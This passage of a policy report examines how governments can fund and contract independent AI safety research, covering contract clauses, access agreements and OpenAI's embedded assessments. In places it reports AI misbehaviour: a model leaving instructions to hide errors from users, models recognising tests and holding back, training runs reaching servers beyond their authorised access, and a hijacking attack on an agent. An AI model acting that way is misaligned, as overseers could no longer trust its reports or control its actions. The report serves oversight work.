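A donor might withdraw its credits after a quarrel or a change of strategy. It might also technically keep its promise while limiting how fast the lab can use the credits or excluding the donor's newest model. A foreign government could also restrict access. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Britain announced in October that it had regained access. When a reporter asked whether this would last, the AI minister said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

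If the lab spread everything evenly over five years, for example, it would have £20 million in cash and £40 million in credits each year. If one company then pulled out, replacing its credits at list price would cost £20 million a year, the lab's entire cash budget. The lab would have to cut its use of AI sharply, and any system that depended on that company's model would stop until staff had rebuilt it. Such an interruption would inconvenience a vaccine project, but it would be much more serious for a service that watches for outbreaks.

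The lab can limit the damage by making sure its essential systems also run on another company's model, or on one it can download and keep. A downloaded model may be less capable, but nobody else can switch it off. The lab should also keep some cash in reserve.

Nvidia's offer of October 2026 carries less of this risk. The company promised British safety researchers $50 million of computing a year for five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Nvidia says British cloud companies will supply the computing and most of it will go to the wider research community. Researchers could use it to run downloadable models without any frontier developer watching, but they could not run OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models unless those companies shared the model files. Nvidia could still end the gift, and it profits when people use more AI, but it has less at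 stake in a report on one developer's model.

### The Health Effects Institute

American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar problem in the 1970s. The agency needed research on whether vehicle exhaust harmed people, and neither side trusted studies that the other had paid for. In 1980 they set up a non-profit, the Health Effects Institute, and agreed to share the cost equally. The companies divided their half according to their sales. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, became its first chair.

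The sponsors can suggest priorities, but they don't choose the studies. A research committee of independent scientists picks the topics, invites proposals and oversees the work. A separate review committee, which had no part in choosing the study, then examines the finished report and writes a commentary. The institute publishes the report and commentary together, whether or not the sponsors like the result. It does not recommend policies, so both sides can accept a finding and still disagree about policy.

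The institute's best-known test involved a study it had not funded. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on about 8,000 adults they had followed in six American cities for about 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this work when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it refused and asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

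The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and gave it the confidential records. The team first checked samples of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the calculations. It then tried different statistical methods and added other factors that might have explained the result. In 2000 it reported few errors, none of which mattered, and an estimate very close to Harvard's. Its new finding was that the effect was stronger among people with less education.

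After the reanalysis, opponents could no longer plausibly claim that nobody outside Harvard had checked the figures. The political argument continued, though, and in 2018 the EPA proposed to restrict its use of studies whose raw data were not public, which would have affected the Six Cities study.

A funder of AI safety research could copy much of this. Training logs, like medical records, often contain material that nobody should publish, but a trusted team could read them in confidence and report whether the developer's conclusions hold. Developers could pay in proportion to their sales, so that none of them would gain by staying out. Most importantly, they could pay in cash rather than model credits, because only cash can fund scientists the developers dislike, as the carmakers' money could.

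The institute also had advantages that an AI version would lack. Researchers could study the air without carmakers' permission, and the university that owned the Six Cities records wanted an outside check, whereas an AI developer can refuse one. Carmakers had a legal reason to cooperate, since the Clean Air Act barred them from using emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health. The reanalysis took about three years, and an AI developer might replace a model several times in that period. An AI institute would need standing teams with access already agreed, so that they could begin a reanalysis within days.

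### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body they had founded that year. Together with philanthropists, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, they promised more than $10 million for outside researchers, mainly to develop better ways to test models for dangerous abilities.

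This money goes to people who don't work for the developers and funds some of the same work as the Alignment Project. Because it is pooled, a researcher who criticises one company doesn't have to ask that company alone for the next grant. But no government pays half the cost or has a say in the fund's rules. A separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed the grants until it closed in 2025. The Forum then took over, which brought the fund closer to the companies whose models its researchers study.

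A public funder could offer to match developers' money on condition that one independent committee chose the projects and another reviewed the results. The developers would lose some control over how their money was spent, but people would have more reason to believe a favourable finding. If a developer turned down the offer, the funder would have some evidence of how much that developer valued independent research.

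## What the contract should secure

A public funder is entitled only to what its agreement with a developer provides. The US defence department has signed agreements with several frontier developers, and part of the text is public because journalists sued for copies. In July 2025 it made awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The companies agreed mainly to build prototypes for military use, but also to forecast the risks of their own future models.

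### The Pentagon's risk forecasts

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents. Each company agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Its engineers and policy staff would also join officials in tabletop exercises, talking through how they would handle an imagined crisis. The contracts' stated reason is that frontier developers are good at forecasting risks and know what is coming next, so they can warn the Pentagon about new dangers in time for it to prepare.

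Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products. She said developers had so far offered little evidence in their forecasts and stressed risks that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race. She would rely on independent assessment instead.

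Her objection is strongest if the Pentagon has nobody to check the forecasts. Soon after the awards, she pointed out that the Pentagon had just halved its operational testing office, as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*. But only a developer knows what it plans to train next, so independent assessors can't fully replace its forecasts. The Pentagon could make the forecasts easier to check by asking for dates and probabilities. If a developer gives a 60% chance that its next model will be able to break into a hospital network unaided, officials can test the model when it arrives. After a few dozen such predictions, they would know how far to trust the developer's figures.

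The $200 million ceiling is a poor guide to what the Pentagon has paid. The Pentagon committed $1.9 million to OpenAI at the start, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. HigherGov, a database of US government contracts, still lists the agreement's value as no more than $1,999,999, after a one-year extension to June 2027.

The Intercept's articles do not describe a finished forecast, a standard it must meet or a separate price for it. The Pentagon redacted its descriptions of work that it added later and the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 agreement. The final wording is also in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the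 signed contract, then said that it was not the final version. OpenAI says it rejected the wording.

It is also unclear whether the companies handed over their models' *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. With the weights, the government could test a model without going through its developer. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that sharing them would be "a big deal" and that he would have liked more information.

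### The question and the test of success

Suppose a department pays a developer £6 million for an 18-month study of whether a new training method makes a model give fewer deceptive answers. The contract has to define a deceptive answer, for example as one that contradicts a fact in the model's instructions even though the same model states that fact correctly when asked directly.

The developer will train four pairs of models. The two models in a pair differ only in whether the developer used the new method, and each answers 2,000 questions. The method passes if it cuts the share of deceptive answers by at least three percentage points. If that share is normally about 10%, the margin of error for comparing two models is about 1.7 points, which is small enough to detect a cut of three. With 200 answers each, the margin would be about 5.5 points, and the study could easily miss a cut of that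 size. The study needs several pairs because two models can differ by chance even after the same training.

The contract also needs a separate test of whether the developer has done the work. The US Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), written for a programme on AI in science, sets completion criteria for each stage. Officials who reject work must describe exactly what is wrong with it, and the company then gets a chance to correct it. Under criteria like these, a developer that had asked only 1,500 questions could not claim to have finished, whatever its results.

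### Paying for the work, whatever it finds

The department pays £1 million in month 3 for a test plan and baseline results, £2 million in month 9 for the first two pairs of models, £1.8 million in month 15 for the other two, and £1.2 million in month 18 for the report. Paying in stages gives the department evidence while it can still change the study. If the baseline rate of deception is 1%, a cut of three percentage points is impossible, and the department can redesign the study after spending £1 million instead of £6 million. Under the Department of Energy's terms, officials have ten business days to accept or reject the work for each stage, and the company can request payment only after they accept it.

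The department should pay the same amount for a negative result. The Energy Department's terms would need changing here, because its stage for building an AI model requires the model to perform as specified. If a safety study used similar wording, the developer would get paid only if the training method worked. If £1.2 million depended on a cut of three points and the true cut were 2.6, the developer would be tempted to drop some of the awkward questions as ambiguous.

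The *fixed-price level-of-effort contract* in US procurement rules is a better template. It pays a research contractor for an agreed amount of effort, not for results. Because effort is hard to verify, the department should instead pay for completed experiments, which here means eight trained models and a recorded response to each of 16,000 questions.

### Raw data and code

Suppose the developer's summary in month 9 reports that deceptive answers fell from 10% to 6%. The new method may have achieved this only by making the model refuse more questions. For example, the old model might have answered all 2,000 questions, 200 of them deceptively, while the new one answered only 1,200, 120 of them deceptively. The new model would then deceive on 6% of the questions but still in 10% of its answers, so the method would have failed the test despite appearing to pass. The department could see this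 in the raw data but not in the summary.

The standard US clause on data is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.227-14 Rights in Data-General* (2014). It gives the government unlimited rights in data "first produced in the performance of this contract", so officials could use the study's answers and scores as they liked and pass them to anyone. But the clause does not entitle the government to receive the data. The contract must also specify which data the contractor has to deliver, according to guidance in an archived edition of the regulation's *Subpart 27.4- Rights in Data and Copyrights*.

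The Department of Energy's definition of an "AI artifact" is a useful starting point for that list because it includes datasets, code, prompts, outputs, weights and test suites. The department should add abandoned runs. If a method does nothing and the developer makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success, the chance that at least one will is about 40%.

Under the standard clause, a developer may withhold trade secrets developed with its own money and supply a functional description instead. In this study, that would probably apply to the code for the training method. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has optional versions of the clause for such cases. Alternates II and III let officials order delivery of the withheld data or software, with limits on how they use it. Alternate V lets them inspect withheld data at the developer's premises for up to three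 years after they accept the last of the work. An inspector could use this to confirm that the two models in each pair differed only in the new method.

The clause leaves one loophole. A developer could test several versions of the method with its own money and bring only the promising ones into the study, which would leave the other results outside the contract. The department should therefore ask for a list of every run that used the method, whoever paid for it.

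### Sharing and publishing the results

The funder will want outside researchers to check the developer's data. Under the standard US terms, officials may not show a company's trade secrets to anyone outside government without the company's permission, except for purposes listed in the contract. The Department of Energy's list lets non-profit research institutions see such data to evaluate the work. The funder should agree on a similar exception before signing, because the developer may be less willing to grant one once it has seen the results.

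The Energy Department has open and proprietary versions of its data terms. Under the proprietary version, companies can keep most results confidential for some years. The period suggested in the department's sample data-sharing agreement is five years, by which time the model studied would be long out of date. Companies cannot withhold a summary report, or general test results "demonstrating technical breakthroughs, milestones or achievements". This wording suits a programme meant to show progress, but in a safety study it could let officials release detailed results only when the method worked.

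Under the standard US clause, both sides may publish the results unless the contract provides otherwise. This means the developer can't stop the department from publishing, but it can announce the favourable results in month 9 and leave out the rest. The £6 million contract should therefore bar both sides from announcing partial results and set a publication date in month 20.

The developer would have thirty days to request redactions, and could request them only to protect security or trade secrets. It could not remove the main rates, the numbers behind them or the test of success. If the two sides disagreed about a passage, an expert they chose at the start would decide, and the rest of the report would appear on time. The published version should mark every cut and give the reason.

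### Records, staff and incidents

The standard federal clause on inspecting research lets officials evaluate the work and visit the premises at all reasonable times. The clause on audit and records mainly covers costs, so an auditor could use it to see what the company spent on computing but not to read the model's answers. The Department of Energy's terms go further and require companies to provide any documents or site access that the department or federal auditors request for work related to the agreement.

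The study's contract should name the records that matter most: the register of training runs, every version of the scoring instructions, and the messages in which staff decided to exclude data. If the scoring instructions changed in month 13, after half the results were in, officials should ask why, but the final report might not mention the change.

The people who ran the study also know things they never wrote down, such as which result surprised them. In its ordinary contracts, the Energy Department can require a company to give notice, explain why and get written approval before replacing named staff. The £6 million contract should name the lead scientist and the person in charge of scoring, and let both talk to officials without a manager present. The sample agreement also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop staff from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators.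 A misleading safety result might not count as any of these, so the department should add it to the list.

US defence contractors that hold sensitive information generally have 72 hours to report a cyber incident after they discover it. For this study, an incident should also include a model escaping its test environment, test questions leaking into the training data, and any error that makes delivered data unreliable. The 72 hours start only when somebody notices the incident, and OpenAI took weeks to notice in the Medicare case, so the contract should also say how often the developer must search its logs.

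### What the department knows at each stage

Suppose the new method works mainly by making the model refuse questions. The table compares what the department would learn from the developer's summaries with what it would learn under the full contract.

| Month | From summaries alone | With the clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer will study deceptive answers | What counts as deceptive, how many questions each model will get, and which result would count as failure |
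| 3 | The work has started | The baseline rate is high enough to show a cut of three points, and the developer has tried the method before |
| 9 | Deception fell from 10% to 6% | The new model refused 800 questions and deceived just as often when it answered |
| 15 | The other two pairs gave similar results | The developer abandoned one run and changed the scoring instructions in month 13 |
| 18 | The method "shows promise" | An outside team has recalculated the figures, and the method failed the agreed test |
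| 20 | Nothing more, if the developer prefers silence | The public can read the report and see where the developer made cuts |

Even under the full contract, the department can't be sure that the model behaves the same way outside the test, which is one reason to withhold some questions from the developer.

### Agreements outside the standard rules

The Pentagon's agreements with the four developers are *other transactions*. Congress created these agreements to let agencies work outside most procurement rules, partly to attract companies that dislike those rules. Courts sometimes read an important mandatory clause into an ordinary federal contract when officials left it out, but in an other transaction the government can generally rely only on the rights it negotiated and the few that the law requires. For example, prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must normally give Congress's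 auditor access to records, but there are exceptions and officials can waive the requirement.

This freedom can help a funder of safety research. The standard clauses were not written for unreleased AI models, and officials can use an other transaction to ask for access to one. But this freedom also favours the stronger side, which may well be the developer. A department should start from the standard clauses and record its reason for dropping any of them.

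The Pentagon can also follow a successful prototype with a production contract without a new competition, if it awarded the first agreement competitively. A developer may therefore be forecasting the risks of a model it hopes to sell to the same customer.

### Britain's single-source rules

Britain's defence ministry often has to buy from the only company that can do the work. Under the Defence Reform Act 2014, it regulates the price of large contracts that it awards without competition:

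price = allowable costs × (1 + profit rate)

A cost is allowable if it is appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable. The company must report its costs and let the defence ministry examine its records, which is known as *open-book* reporting. The rules originally applied to contracts worth £5 million or more, so they would have covered a £6 million study for the ministry. If the profit rate were 9%, the developer would have to justify about £5.5 million of costs. The rules would not cover the same study for AISI, which is not part of the defence ministry, but any department could ask for similar terms.

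Officials can use cost records to decide which parts of a safety report to question. If the computing bill covers twelve training runs and the report describes eight, officials should ask about the other four. If time sheets show that two people scored 16,000 responses in a 40-hour week, they spent an average of 18 seconds on each. Cost records can't establish whether a finding is true, because a developer can spend every pound as promised and still ask the wrong questions.

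Developers may strongly resist open-book terms because their model training costs would interest rivals. If a department has to concede something, it should give up access to detailed cost records before access to raw results.

### Developers' objections

Developers can reasonably object to handing over some material on security grounds. The raw answers may show how to get around a model's safeguards, and the weights would be a target for theft. The department could leave the weights with the developer and have its own staff and the outside team run their tests there. Both groups could also read the most sensitive answers on a secure computer at the developer's office. The department should still get copies of everything else, because a developer can withdraw access to its office. For files that stay with the developer, the department could ask for a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated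 from a file's contents, on the day each file is created. If anybody later changes the file, the code will no longer match.

A developer may also fear that inspectors will pass its trade secrets to a rival. Under Alternate V of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's clause, a company can get a different inspector if it shows that the first may have a conflict of interest. But officials can ask the company to justify marking information as confidential, and may ignore the marking if it gives no justification within 60 days.

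Developers also complain about delay, so the department should accept deadlines of its own. The Department of Energy's terms set a 30-day limit for paying an accepted request and bar site visits from unduly delaying the work. If officials miss a deadline, the department should extend the developer's deadlines but not treat the officials' silence as approval.

Some developers may refuse these terms because £6 million is a small sum to them. The department could then pay a university to test the method on a model that anyone can download. The result would be weaker evidence about the developer's newest systems, but other researchers could check it.

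### When the customer and the developer fall out

A dispute unrelated to the research can end a research contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the developers' models on its classified networks. According to The Intercept, Anthropic refused to sign an agreement that didn't ban the use of its technology for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed its own agreement on 27 February.

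On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let the Pentagon keep the company's products out of its own work and its contractors' work. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes a lawyer named Rozenshtein as saying, "The correct response is to just cancel the contract and walk away."

Anthropic challenged both decisions in court. In August a judge in California struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It accepted that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm (Steptoe, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority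 Under FASCSA*), and relied partly on evidence that Anthropic's model had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers, and by 1 May it had agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified systems, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Switching to them was harder. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Anthropic's model in the bombardment of Iran despite the ban. The Pentagon had given itself until 30 September to end all work involving Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

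A funder of safety research would be in a worse position than the Pentagon. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic's model with OpenAI's, but the funder would have no substitute supplier, because OpenAI could not forecast the risks of Anthropic's next model. The dispute may also make developers more reluctant to start negotiations if refusing one term can cost them far more than the contract is worth. A department could keep safety research in a separate agreement from its other purchases, although this would not protect the research from a government-wide ban.

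The contract for the £6 million study should provide for either side leaving early. The Department of Energy's sample agreement lets either party leave on thirty days' notice without giving a reason. A developer that disliked the results in month 9 could use such a clause to give up the remaining £3 million and avoid a finding that might cost it much more in sales. The study's contract should require a departing developer to hand over all data and records before it goes, and to give officials another 90 days to inspect what it withheld. The developer should also send data to an independent custodian every month, so that the funding department does not have to rely on its goodwill if it leaves. The department's rights in the data should outlast the agreement, as they do in the sample.

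If the study ended in month 10 under these terms, the department would hold the test plan, the list of runs and the responses to 8,000 questions. It could publish the results from the first two pairs, but could not say whether the method would have worked in the other two.

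## Access that developers grant by agreement

Developers also let outsiders test their models and read internal material without a research contract. These *access agreements* are voluntary, and the developer can usually end them. The access they grant ranges from an ordinary customer account to a desk inside the company. Before relying on an agreement, a funder should work out which safety claims it would let someone test.

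### The ladder of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three kinds. An evaluator with *black-box* access can question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds some measurements from inside the model. *White-box* access lets the evaluator examine all the model's internal workings and retrain it. The paper treats background information and time separately. The ladder below combines access to the model with access to information about it.

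| What the outsider can use | A safety claim this can test | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Customers can't easily get dangerous help from it, and attackers can't easily hijack it | Abilities that the safeguards hide, and all unreleased models |
| A version with safeguards removed | The model lacks a dangerous ability | Whether the model recognised the test and held back |
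| The model's internal workings | The model is not concealing an ability or its reasons for acting | How the model came to behave as it does |
| Training checkpoints and data | Training did not reward deception, and the developer did not train the model to pass the test | What the model did when the company's own staff used it |
| Records, staff and procedures | The developer's monitoring works, and people act on its warnings | Anything that nobody recorded or will talk about |

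Access to the public product is enough to find some serious flaws. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for users. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, and the team then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

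Evaluators need the safeguards switched off to find out what a model can do. According to OpenAI, AISI tested GPT‑5.6 Sol's hacking skills with the classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) disabled. Suppose a model completes 2% of hacking tasks with its filters on and 40% with them off. The filters then provide nearly all of the protection, and a department should worry about anyone who could steal the model or get around the filters.

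A model may also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, argued that this undermines the evidence from ordinary tests and that evaluators therefore need white-box access. Measurements from inside the model can also reveal rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the probability that the model assigns to that answer.

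*Checkpoints* are copies of a model that the developer saves during training. They can show when a behaviour began, and the training data may show why. OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone with only the finished model might never learn how that started. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, argues that an outsider also needs such data to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down (TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*).

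The study of how often a developer's agents exceed their authorised access needs the company's records and staff. A copy of the model would not show that one of its training runs had reached a Medicare server in June.

An outsider can have a higher level of access without having the lower ones. An auditor could read incident records without using a model, and anyone can examine the inside of a model that its developer has released for download. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several reports on downloadable models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families as having "no company involvement".

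Time limits matter at every level of access. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators may get no time before a release, less than a week, or more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who discovers on the third day of five that the test software was broken has little chance to start again, and may report the model's low score as the limit of its ability.

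### What AISI and CAISI have agreed

AISI relies on developers' consent to test unreleased models. OpenAI says it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both AISI and CAISI. According to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), in 2025 it gave AISI, CAISI's predecessor and three private groups early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final release candidates. An evaluator who tests checkpoints from different dates can see whether a late round of training changed the results.

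In December 2025 AISI and Google DeepMind agreed to do research together. Google DeepMind said it would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two organisations planned to publish together. Their first topics included how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how a model might harm a user's wellbeing while following instructions. AISI can probably learn more from working alongside the company's scientists than from a few days of testing. But it will also co-author some of the results, so somebody else should check those.

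CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to the 2024 announcement, the government would get access to major new models before and after their release, and would do joint research with the companies on the models' risks. The announcement did not specify how many days testers would get. A developer could keep a promise of access before release by giving them five days with the finished product. The announcement also did not specify whether developers would switch off their safeguards for the tests, or what would happen if testers found a serious danger and the company wanted to release the model anyway.

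An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary federal review of frontier models. Outsiders know very little about how the US government judges the models it sees. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues that the administration is in effect regulating AI through a secret framework for deciding which models companies can release. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. The government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* revealed the framework only "very partly". Until the criteria are public, a funder outside the US can't tell what it means for a model to pass.

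It is also unclear how voluntary such a review is when the government can pressure a company in other ways. A developer that has agreements with two governments may be unable to satisfy both, as the White House's reported request to withhold new models from AISI showed.

In late September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to monitor their systems' abilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and this wording doesn't specify how much access the auditor must get, so a company could arguably comply by letting an auditor read only its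 written policies.

### The embedded assessments of November 2026

Outside evaluators have examined more than finished models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told METR how its staff used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public facts that could appear in the public version.

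From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into OpenAI. The company gave them computers that stayed in the building, and someone accompanied them during the visit. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The researchers could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

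On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments, and the terms differ considerably between agreements.

| Assessor | Subject | Scope | Does OpenAI pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods | Yes |
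| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Yes |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and whether OpenAI's monitors catch misbehaviour | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run; scope of the monitoring study not yet settled | No |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough | Approved models, documents and researchers | No |

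*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and gets a reward for success. It is where a model might learn that cheating pays, so METR's subject is well chosen. METR also has unusual freedom to decide what to look for. But the assessment covers one run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones. METR had wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. (Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the magazine discloses.)

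Transluce, a non-profit, plans to examine in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results when it decides whether to release a model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Governments should be especially interested in this because a company can run excellent tests and ignore the results, and nobody could detect that by testing the model.

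Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Its help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a funder should not count work designed to help a developer's engineers as a check on what those engineers say.

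### Apollo's terms

Apollo has published the most detail about its arrangement. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI will supply selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and test results. Apollo will also see records of changes that staff made during training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, threaten security or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but OpenAI could still withhold an unfavourable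 record that is also sensitive. For example, a log that shows how a model escaped its restrictions would help an attacker bypass them.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Suppose 40 engineers worked on a training run and five of them know that its monitoring failed for a week. If Apollo interviewed eight at random, it would have about a 69% chance of speaking to at least one of the five. If OpenAI picked the eight, the chance could be anything from zero to 100%, and Apollo couldn't tell what it was. Choosing even a few interviewees at random would help.

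Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on testing, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but again may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. METR and Redwood did not have that right in the summer.

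The rule for what staff say is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, a step the agreement calls *attestation*. If an engineer mentions the week without monitoring, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs, but it has to ask OpenAI if it can't access them. If OpenAI declines, the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow Apollo to report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusion.

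This is somewhat reasonable, because an engineer may be mistaken and the company should have a chance to correct a false story before it appears. The right to report a refusal also discourages OpenAI from refusing, since readers will suspect the worst. But readers may not know what to suspect, because "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement relevant to internal monitoring" could refer to a missing week or to a minor disagreement over dates.

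### "Employee-like access"

In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI appears to be the first of the two to put this into practice. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will provide meaningful oversight.

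OpenAI's November terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). An employee with a safety concern may not want OpenAI involved. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

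Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators before the company dismissed him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. He has a grievance, but he is right that it was an overpromise, as anyone can check by comparing the promise with the terms.

OpenAI linked the programme to a different commitment, saying that the assessments support its pledges under the White House Accord (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). This is plausible, since the accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise. He still welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI gave them access voluntarily.

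OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It said it expects to deepen these relationships over time and help establish good practice. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and ask OpenAI for statements about what they have learned informally.

The reply is partly right. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, and a 2025 standard called AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access" for the question under study, but neither phrase would settle whether an assessor should read Slack. AEF-1's lead author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, so one of the four assessors is well placed to write a better rule. But the lack of a standard can't explain the gap between the promise and the terms, because "employee-like" was already a standard. OpenAI could compare an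 assessor's permissions with those of an employee who does similar work and publish the differences.

Developers also fear that an assessor will carry secrets to a rival. This is a real risk, since some assessors, such as METR, work with several developers. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, logs of the files visitors open, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. With these precautions, OpenAI could let assessors search messages about a particular training run without giving them access to every private conversation in the company.

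### Who should pay the assessors

OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire. METR and Transluce take no fee but may accept computing or model credits. METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and that companies have given it access and *tokens*, the units in which developers measure and charge for a model's use.

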